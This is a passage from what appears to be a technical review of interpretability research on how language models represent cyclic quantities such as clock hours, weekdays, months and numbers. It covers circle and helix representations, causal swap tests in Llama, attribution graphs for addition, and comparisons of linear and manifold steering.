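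which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle.

Take 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock, where the answer is 2. With the first axis pointing at twelve and the second at three, eight lies at (−0.5, −0.866) and six at (−1, 0). The Clock computes

(−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866

and the point (0.5, 0.866) is two o'clock.

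The Pizza algorithm averages the points to (−0.75, −0.433), in the direction of seven o'clock. The line through this midpoint and the centre runs from seven to one, and it represents the answer 2 because 7 + 7 and 1 + 1 both give 2 on the clock. A simple version of the algorithm turns the line into an answer by subtracting absolute values. The first coordinate is |−0.75| − |−0.433| = 0.317, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.612 for the second. The point (0.317, 0.612) is at about 63 degrees, closest to two o'clock at 60 degrees.

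The Clock works equally well for 10 + 4, but the Pizza fails. Since 10 and 4 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoints for 9 + 3 and 11 + 5 are also at the centre, so the same midpoint corresponds to three different answers: 2 for 10 + 4, 12 for 9 + 3 and 4 for 11 + 5.

Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. When they left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the one-circle scores, and the Clock formula only 75%. They also measured how the score changes when each number's vector is changed slightly. A network that begins by averaging the vectors should respond to both changes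 in the same way. The cosine similarity of the two responses was 0.99 in this network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

The two networks share a parametrized family, the circle, and a transformation rule, "adds *b*, modulo 59". Neither gives a reason to expect errors on opposite numbers. A geometric description gives one only if it includes what happens between the input circle and the output circle.

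Small changes in design can affect which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and free, and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention became freer. The switch required freer attention in wider networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met the team's strict criterion for circular representations. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

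The two kinds of network can share a more abstract description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisions. Each cluster of neurons favours answers spaced roughly evenly through the range, such as about every fourth number, and combining the clusters singles out one answer. This description applies to more networks, but it can't predict an error that only the Pizza network makes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a related mechanism outside transformers, in a small image generator that adds by combining periodic features through the same trigonometric identities.

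### Weekdays and months in language models

All these networks learned only modular addition. To find out whether language models also use circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles of weekdays and months but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have these circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

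The team then changed the day inside the model. They took the top five principal components of the activation at the day's token and fitted a plane within them in which the days form a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's calculated position on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so the edit used no activation from a real Thursday prompt. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the point's angle.

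They also tested a plane they found by grouping dictionary features. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, moving the day within this plane shifted the scores by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the directly fitted plane. When they applied both planes unchanged at layer 6, the dictionary's plane still had an effect of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost none. This is some of the best causal evidence that a feature family can capture a manifold the model uses.

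These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they compute the answer by rotation. Engels and colleagues made their edits at the day's own token, before the model copies the day to the final token at around layers 15 to 17. An edit there would change the answer in the same way whether the model used rotation, a lookup table or ordinary addition.

### Numbers on a helix

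In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of *a* itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which makes nine quantities in total. As *a* increases, the activation follows a curve they call a generalised helix, because it goes round several circles while also advancing along a line. For example, 36 lies 6/10 of the way round the period-10 circle and 36/100 of the way round the period-100 circle.

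The helix formula passed a causal test. The researchers changed the first number in a GPT-J prompt, then inserted the formula's activation for the original number and measured how much the original answer's score recovered. The helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of the numbers. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks, including integer division and solving *x* − *a* = 0, which suggests that the model's representation of numbers has structure the helix leaves out.

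At the final token, the activation fits the helix point for *a* + *b*. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build this point from the helices for *a* and *b*, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but their evidence doesn't rule out the Pizza algorithm, which also ends with a point at the angle for *a* + *b*. They acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the multiplication step and that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The evidence was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B than for the other two models, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

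### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked what rule Llama-3.1-8B applies when it answers calendar questions. They tested every starting month with offsets of up to two years, and did the same for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock. The table shows the model's accuracy by the size of the sum before wrapping, with January and Monday counted as 1. For example, six months after August gives 8 + 6 = 14, which is in the second cycle.

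| Task | Sum in first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

A model that answered by rotating the circle should answer "four months after November" at least as accurately as "four months after January". These errors are therefore evidence against rotation, even without examining the model's internals, but they don't establish what the model does instead.

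#### Finding where the sum happens

To locate the computation, the team used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which few dimensions of an activation carry a given variable. It applies the swap test of causal abstraction to those dimensions alone, replacing the original prompt's activation *h*ₒ with

*h* = *h*ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*꜀ − *R*ᵀ*h*ₒ)

Here *h*꜀ is the activation from another prompt, and the columns of the matrix *R* are perpendicular unit vectors. The formula replaces the original activation's components along those directions with the other activation's components and leaves the rest unchanged.

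Suppose the original prompt is "two months after April" and the other prompt is "six months after October". If *R* captures the starting month, the model should now answer December, two months after October. Training adjusts *R* to make such answers likely and leaves the model unchanged. Feucht and colleagues repeated this at every layer for the starting month, the offset and the result, always at the final token.

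The results changed abruptly at layer 18. Just before that layer's MLP, swapping eight dimensions changed the starting month as predicted in 93.4% of tests and the offset in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the result could now be swapped in 85.2% of tests. Weekdays and hours followed the same pattern. In plain addition, the two summands were harder to separate, but the result could also be swapped after the layer 18 MLP.

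The team then looked for the circle of months. They found it at the month's own token throughout the layers, as Engels and colleagues would have expected. But at the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the two inputs. They searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a circle in smaller ones.

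#### Moving 14 between prompts

The decisive experiments tested whether the model computes sums such as 14, which it would never do if it only rotated a circle of months. Feucht and colleagues copied the result from "6+8=" into questions about months. If the model represents the sum as a number and converts it to a month later, it should answer February whatever the original question. This kind of transfer worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the unmodified model answers correctly.

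They also copied in the other direction, from "What month is six months after August?" into an unrelated addition prompt. In over 60% of cases with months, the model produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and never produced the name of a month. The experiment also distinguished 3 from 15, although both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

The same method shows where many mistakes arise. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the result into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Neither the picture of a circle nor the rule "adds 20, modulo 12" would lead a researcher to look for this kind of error.

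Sutter and colleagues had shown that a learned subspace can produce the predicted answers even if the model doesn't normally use it. These results are harder to dismiss on those grounds because the subspaces for month questions and for addition were trained separately, so nothing in the training rewarded an output of 14 on a month question.

The copying also raised the probability of answers exactly 100 too high, sometimes making them the most likely answers. For example, copying six months after August into an addition prompt raised the probability of 114 as well as 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in calendar questions, which would leave the hundreds digit undetermined, but they didn't test this explanation.

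#### Number circles inside a calendar question

Llama does use circles to add months, but they are circles of numbers rather than of months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to find the cosine and sine of the sum for each period from 1 to 150. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. The same probes also revealed circles in the calendar questions, although nobody had trained them on any. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the method as several small sums in parallel. For 6 + 8:

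- with period 2, 0 + 0 = 0
- with period 5, 1 + 3 = 4
- with period 10, 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

These circles give only the last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 all look the same. The circle with period 20 helps, because it puts 14 opposite both 4 and 24.

The addition relies on very few neurons. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, the team found 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that write mainly into the subspace for the sum. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. One pair responds to whether the sum is odd or even, and silencing only this pair shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

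Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. The team suggests that this lets the model multiply the two, as the Clock algorithm requires.

Silencing all 28 neurons cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, and from 81% to 37% on month questions with offsets of up to a year. Silencing all the other neurons in the same MLP instead left accuracy at 86% and 78%. The list of 28 is probably incomplete, because most of the new errors occurred when both summands were large, which suggests that the missing neurons have long periods.

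The evidence from steering is weaker. The team set the angle on every circle to match a chosen sum. For the question "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but only after the team enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. That shows the circles can control the answer, but it's poor evidence that they determine it at their usual size. Steering also worked well for most targets on "seven months after January" but had almost no effect on "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

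Weekdays are the least convincing case. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday sums into addition prompts, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. In the steering experiments, they counted Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings because those gave the best results, which they concede is messy. Unlike months, weekdays have no standard numbering. The neurons clearly matter for weekday questions, since silencing them cut accuracy from 92% to 41%, but how the model numbers the days is still unclear.

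#### From picture to rule

The model does represent months on a circle, but the circle didn't show which rule the model applies. Establishing that rule required causal tests at the final token near layer 18, where the model combines its inputs.

Geometry was still useful. Goodfire reports that the team wouldn't have found the mechanism without earlier work on number circles. The result covers only one model and one kind of question. Feucht and colleagues didn't test subtraction, such as four months before July, or questions about the distance between two months. Another model might well rotate its month circle.

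### An attribution graph for 36 + 59

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described addition in the grouped-node format. They built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and merged similar features into labelled boxes. On the path that computes the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" excite a feature for that combination, which excites features for sums ending in 5. In parallel, other paths estimate the size of the sum with low or moderate precision, and one of their features responds to sums near 92. Combining a size in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

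The graph includes an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and finding their sum. Ameisen and colleagues found features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The model needs this step because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't pick out a particular sum. A feature adds up the contributions of its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose a feature that reads the numbers directly is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, their totals equal the combined totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same numbers in the same positions. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore activate the feature too, so it can't respond only to sums of 5.

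They tested the graph by reversing the sign of the features in one grouped node at a time. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The grouped nodes correctly predicted which part of the answer would survive, but not what the new digit would be. The team noticed that 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

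To see how the features behave on other sums, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one for last digits as a regular grid of points. They also examined the connections among the features active on these sums and found the same kinds of steps as in the graph for 36 + 59. The boxes are useful for other sums largely because of these plots.

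### What each format predicts about a new sum

Based on the graph for 36 + 59, a researcher would expect 46 + 29, which makes 75, to activate the same lookup feature. They would also expect suppressing "ends in 6" to change the last digit of the answer but leave it in the seventies. For 47 + 28, which also makes 75, they could infer only that some other lookup feature probably exists, and would have to find it in the plots or compute a new graph.

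The helix formula covers both sums. It gives the activation for 75, which lies halfway round the circle with period 10 and three quarters of the way round the circle with period 100. The geometric description also predicts the effects of damage, while the transformation rule "adds the two numbers" predicts only the answer. For example, if an experimenter silences the neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, the model should start to confuse 75 with 74 and 76.

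A rule is much more useful if it specifies an intermediate value. For nine months after October, "add, then convert" implies that the model represents the number 19 at layer 18, and that copying this representation into an addition prompt will make the model output 19 or perhaps 119. It also implies that the model is more likely to get this question wrong than nine months after January. "Rotate by nine months" also gives July but has none of these implications.

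These predictions concern different models, so comparing them isn't a fair test of the formats. The accounts may partly describe the same method, since a circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, while a line and a circle with period 100 encode the rough size. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, but also found important features that periodic functions can't describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. They didn't test whether Haiku uses number circles, and Feucht and colleagues didn't build an attribution graph for Llama.

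None of the formats yet covers how Llama converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues left this step for future work, although most of Llama's wrong answers about months appear to arise there. Those answers are quite regular, often off by a constant number of months, so there is probably a mechanism to find.

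## Steering experiments: what each format lets an experimenter change

In a steering experiment, the experimenter tries to set the quantity a manifold represents to a chosen value, then checks whether the model behaves as it would if it had reached that value by itself. To do this, the experimenter needs a description of the manifold that includes a coordinate for expressing the current and desired values, and a map that turns the desired value back into an activation.

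*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, combines the two in one formula. If *e*(*x*) is the coordinate of the activation *x*, and γ(*z*) is the activation for the coordinate *z*, then raising the quantity by α gives

*x*′ = *x* + γ(*e*(*x*) + α) − γ(*e*(*x*))

and leaves the rest of *x* alone. If γ is a straight line in the direction *w*, the added vector is always α*w*. That is linear steering in its usual form, where the experimenter adds the same "steering vector" to every activation. On a curve, the right vector depends on the starting point. On the imaginary clock, for example, the step from three to four points in exactly the opposite direction to the step from nine to ten. The twelve one-hour steps add up to zero, so no fixed vector can mean "one hour later".

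### One curve for activations and another for outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of steering in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, near the end of the network.

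They first reduced these activations to their top 64 principal components. Then they averaged the activations for each correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count toward the average for Wednesday. Finally, they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months, with an angle as its intrinsic coordinate, and an open curve for letters and ages, with the place in the sequence as its coordinate. The result is a parametrized family, given by a function *s* from coordinates to activations.

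The team did the same for the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that Llama gave to the seven days, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two such lists of probabilities, *p* and *q*, as

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. A second spline through the average outputs gives what they call the behaviour manifold. For weekdays this is also a loop, because Llama puts most of the probability on one day and much of the remainder on its neighbours.

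If the two curves have the same geometry, two days that are far apart along one should also be far apart along the other. The first two columns of the table below show how well distances along the behaviour curve correlate with distances along the activation curve and with straight-line distances between activations.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, manifold steering | Departure, linear steering |
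|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

### From Monday to Thursday

The last two columns come from interventions. To steer from one answer to another, the team replaced the activation at layer 28 with a point π(*t*), where *t* goes from 0 to 1 in 50 steps, and let the rest of the network run. The two methods choose the point differently:

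linear steering: π(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t* *h*₁

manifold steering: π(*t*) = *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *t* *u*₁)

Here *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the average activations for the two answers, and *u*₀ and *u*₁ are their coordinates on the curve.

If the days are evenly spaced along the path from Monday to Thursday, then a third of the way along, manifold steering inserts the average activation for Tuesday, while linear steering inserts a blend of two thirds Monday and one third Thursday. Under manifold steering, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Linear steering made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, which the team calls teleportation. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, adds that partway along the straight line the predicted tokens may not be days.

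The jump suggests that the real loop bends through more than two dimensions, as the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does, because a flat circle wouldn't fully explain it. On a circle of seven days with radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Its inner product is 0.20 with each of those two days and 0.05 with Monday and Thursday, so the model's prediction should become uncertain but still favour Tuesday and Wednesday. If each day instead had its own dimension, the midpoint would be half Monday and half Thursday, with no Tuesday or Wednesday component.

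The team scored each path by how far its outputs departed from the behaviour curve. They computed −log Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) at each of 50 steps, where *p* is the output and *q* is the nearest point on the curve, and added up the results. The total was about 2.8 times lower for manifold steering, averaged over the four tasks. But both totals for weekdays are small. Linear steering's total was 0.93, and an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday scores 0.35 against one that is all Monday, so fewer than three such steps would account for it. Even the straight line must have produced fairly natural outputs for most of the route.

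### Starting from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make Llama produce the outputs at 20 evenly spaced points along the behaviour curve. The search started on the straight line between the two answers and didn't use the activation curve. If natural outputs require natural activations, the search should still end up near the activation curve.

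The activation curve accounted for 77% of the variance (R²) along the optimised paths for weekdays, 75% for months and 78% for letters, compared with 23 to 42% for the straight lines. For ages, the curve accounted for only 47%, compared with 24% for the straight line.

This is good evidence that the curve matters, but some activations far from it can evidently produce nearly the same outputs. For every task except weekdays, the team had to add a small penalty to keep the search from drifting towards activations of unusual length. Natural behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a natural internal state.

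### Two coordinates, and a car on a hill

On a surface, an experimenter would like to change one intrinsic coordinate without changing the other. One experiment tested whether this is possible using a map that Llama has to learn from context. Each position on a 5 × 5 grid was labelled with an arbitrary noun, such as "film" or "rain", and the prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, each a neighbour of the one before. A smooth sheet was then fitted through the average activations for the 25 positions. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the model's vertical position on the grid and left its horizontal position nearly unchanged, and the other coordinate did the reverse. Linear steering made the model's position jump from start to end, skipping the positions between. Because the nouns have no such layout in ordinary text, the model must have built this geometry from the prompt.

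In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, a second coordinate tracks uncertainty about the weekday. The model's answer is less certain when it has to add more days, and the average activations for small and large additions form separate loops, stacked roughly like a cylinder. Steering around a loop changes the day, and the choice of loop changes how widely the model spreads its probability across days.

The last experiment used a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. Steering along a curve fitted to the car's position produced frames of the car moving smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line made the car blurred or ambiguous before it jumped to its destination. The reported correlations, 0.99 for the curve and 0.06 for straight lines, mean little because the "behaviour" is a set of probabilities that the team calculated from the distance between an activation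 and the average activation for each position. This makes the activation and behaviour curves nearly the same. The predicted frames are better evidence because the network itself produces them.

### Is the comparison fair?

The departure score has a similar but milder weakness in the language tasks. The activation curve passes through the average activation for each day, and the behaviour curve passes through the average output for the same day on the same questions. A path through every average activation is therefore likely to score well near each day. The reverse test partly addresses this weakness because its search never used the activation curve. The order of the answers is also independent of the score, since we already know that Tuesday and Wednesday come between Monday and Thursday.

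The two methods differed in more than the path. Manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components of the prompt's activation and kept the rest, whereas linear steering replaced the whole activation. Some of linear steering's bad results may come from losing the information that manifold steering kept.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent check. It used an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama and confined both paths to the same 64 dimensions. The curve's advantage almost disappeared. On weekdays the departure was 0.101 for both methods, and on months it was 0.115 for the curve and 0.112 for the straight line. But neither method steered well in this set-up. On weekdays, the most likely token was a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the steps, and a path that barely affects the model can easily look natural. These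 results don't refute the advantage that Wurgaft and colleagues found, but its size will remain uncertain until someone repeats their experiment with the same dimensions replaced in both conditions.

Replacing an activation can show that a state matters, but not how the network computed it. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 because the model has computed the answer by then. Steering there can't reveal that Llama answers month questions by first computing an ordinary sum ten layers earlier. The team lists control of such intermediate quantities as future work.

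*Single Token Geometry 04*, a critical blog post, makes a broader version of this point. It argues that both fitted curves are traces of the computation rather than the mechanism that produces them, and that the paper never explains what makes a path permissible inside the network. The first criticism is right about the mechanism, but an experimenter can still use a trace to set a value if later layers respond to it.

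Wurgaft and colleagues also suggest that fitting curves to naturally occurring activations helps with the problem that a flexible enough map can match any algorithm to any network. This method removes some freedom because the curve isn't optimized for successful steering, but a spline can still join the average activations in any order.

### Changing one belief without another

Another experiment avoids scoring against a fitted curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one have roughly the right mean and spread. The activations for different means lie on one curve and those for different spreads on another.

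Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. For linear steering, they added a multiple of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. When the mean reached 500, the spread was much too large. Steering along a spline through the average activations for intermediate means brought the mean to 500 and kept the spread close to 100. They fixed the target spread in advance, so this result doesn't depend on how anyone fitted a behaviour curve.

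In the same study, Llama also makes broad predictions without any intervention when its evidence changes, so a broad prediction alone doesn't show that a steered state is unnatural. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switch from around 300 to around 700, the mean of Llama's prediction follows quickly, but the spread widens and takes about 300 more numbers to settle. The problem with linear steering here may be that it changes both the mean and the spread when the experimenter wanted to change only one, and not that it creates an impossible state.

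To control both the mean and the spread freely, an experimenter would need to fit the whole surface rather than a separate curve for each. Sarfati and colleagues found that adding a shift along the mean curve to a shift along the spread curve doesn't reproduce the activations for prompts that differ in both.

They also tried steering with probes, using one probe for each mean. A fixed direction between the probes for 300 and 700 again inflated the spread. A direction that changed gradually from probe to probe kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. A direction that is good for reading a quantity isn't necessarily good for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures this for concepts such as truthfulness. Its best probe directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference between the two classes' average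 activations. An experimenter can push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe directions as along that difference before causing the same side effects. Multiplying the similarity by this factor gives a predicted steering effect roughly a third to two thirds as large as that of the difference of averages.

### Steering without known values

People most often use steering vectors for traits such as power-seeking, which, unlike weekdays and means, don't have known values in a known order. They usually compute the vector by collecting pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and averaging the differences between their activations.

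In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering vectors work for some behaviours and not for others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and the model Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the positive and negative examples well. One would expect this if some behaviours lie on curves, since the one-hour steps around a clock face all point in different directions. Braun concluded that steering vectors fail where a straight line approximates the behaviour poorly. However, the differences could also point in different directions because the examples are noisy or because a "behaviour" is really several unrelated ones, and Braun tested only linear steering.

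In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) calculated how sharply the behaviour responds to small changes in the steering vector. Steering along the most sensitive directions reversed the intended effect in 53 to 100% of cases in each of the 36 conditions they tested. Small errors in a vector might therefore also make steering much worse, even if the underlying representation is straight.

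In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a curved method directly on such traits. They map each activation to a space whose coordinates include products of two or three of its entries, and keep only the main components. In that space they move in a straight line from the average of one class towards the average of the other, which corresponds to a curved path in the original activation space. They then estimate which ordinary activation matches the new point, and add back whatever part of the original activation the components missed.

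On two small models and eight traits, this method beat linear steering in ten of sixteen comparisons, lost in five and tied in one. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering, but it raised rudeness by only 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 86 for linear steering. Its largest advantage was on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Phi-3.5-mini, with an increase of 93 percentage points compared with 2. On that model, linear steering hardly changed any of the four behaviours tested with two-choice questions, although it raised the other four traits by 61 to 90 points. This pattern suggests that the linear baseline was poorly tuned at least as much as it suggests that the representation is curved.

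Curveball steering can map its coordinate back to activations, but the coordinate has no independent meaning. There is no known intermediate state between "not power-seeking" and "power-seeking", as there is between Tuesday and Thursday, so nobody can check whether the steering path passes through the right states. The experiments measure only how strongly the behaviour changes.

#### Learning the path from the outputs

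Oozeer and colleagues tried a different way to do without labels. They define the length of a small step in activation space by how much it changes the model's output, and steer along the shortest path by that measure. To reduce the computation, they train a small network to assign positions to activations so that the distance between any two positions matches the distance between the corresponding outputs. The method needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days, but not the correct answer to any prompt or the order of the days.

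On weekdays, the departure from natural outputs was 12 times lower than for either the spline or the straight line, and on months it was 2.4 times lower than for the better of the two. On letters and ages it was higher than for both. The path for ages visited only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the spline. A likely reason is that the shortest route can skip ages. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one age at a time, moving probability directly from 36 to 91 changes the output less in total than passing through every age in between.

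The learned path also ended with more probability on the target answer in every task, such as 0.79 against 0.14 for ages. This is weak evidence that the path itself is better, because the new method replaces all 4,096 dimensions of the activation while its competitors replace only 64, as the team acknowledges. A straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would end at the same point, so it should give the target answer as much probability, but the team left that control for future work. When they trained similar networks on the 64 dimensions alone, none of them steered the model.

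### Choosing a single feature

An experimenter steers with a dictionary feature by choosing the feature, which is the harder step, and then fixing its activity at a set value while the model runs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses this procedure and reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary report from Anthropic, describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When the researchers asked a model the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second did not change it. The second feature feeds into later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from the code for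 green to the code for blue.

They then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each of ten groups. Each group had three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5. Given only the texts that most activate each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Given also the tokens each feature promotes and its downstream connections, it scored 0.355, a modest gain on a very small test.

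Statistical scores can also misstate the effect of steering a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients used to identify features with the measured effects of steering them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and they had the wrong sign in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

A feature's neighbours also affect what it does. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features whose directions lie in a crowded part of the dictionary need a smaller push to change whether a model refuses a request, and attributed this to steering never being perfectly targeted. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improved steering by combining features with similar directions. Both results support treating features as families, although similar direction is a poor guide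 to which features share a manifold.

### What each format supplies

Of the four formats, only a parametrized family by definition gives an experimenter everything needed for an intervention. Its function gives an activation for every value, and finding the nearest point on the curve gives the value for an activation. A table of average activations is enough for the values it contains, as the character-count substitutions in Haiku showed. A fitted curve adds the values in between, although for weekdays it is unclear what the right output would be halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

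The transformation rule gives the experimenter a coordinate to change and predicts how the output should change with it. For example, "adds 3, modulo 7" implies that changing the starting day from Monday to Tuesday should change the answer from Thursday to Friday. But the rule doesn't map the coordinate back to an activation vector to insert, so the experimenter has to take one from a parametrized family or learn the relevant subspace by swapping activations between prompts.

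The more precise a geometric description is, the more it lets an experimenter change. "The head rotates the curve" and a plot of three principal components are both too vague to act on. If the description specifies the plane and angle of rotation, an experimenter can rotate any activation without first reading its coordinate. To set the hour to ten regardless of its current value, they also need to know which point on the circle represents ten, and that again comes from a parametrized family.

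An experimenter can set the activity of a single dictionary feature along its direction, but on a manifold that activity is rarely the right coordinate to change. In the four-feature clock at ten o'clock, "twelve" has activity 0.5 and "nine" has 0.866. At eleven, these values are swapped. If the experimenter only raises "twelve" to 0.866, both activities are 0.866, which corresponds to half past ten and lies 22% too far from the centre. To reach eleven, the experimenter must also lower "nine" to 0.5.

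A grouped node labelled "starting hour" doesn't specify how active each feature is at each hour. An experimenter can switch the whole group off or scale it up, but setting it to a particular hour requires a table of those activities, which is itself a parametrized family. The weekday experiment in Mistral 7B also combined the two formats, taking the plane from dictionary features and each day's position from a circle.

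## Grouped nodes in attribution graphs, and who can check them

Most readers of an attribution graph want to follow how the model got from the prompt to its answer, not to steer the model with the graph's labelled boxes. How far they can trust the boxes depends on how researchers built the underlying graph and what rule they used to merge features into them.

### From a model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict the MLPs' outputs rather than reconstruct an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one.

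The resulting "replacement model" only roughly approximates the original. The team compared a replacement model with 10 million features to the original 18-layer model, using prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The two models predicted the same next token about half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features still had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

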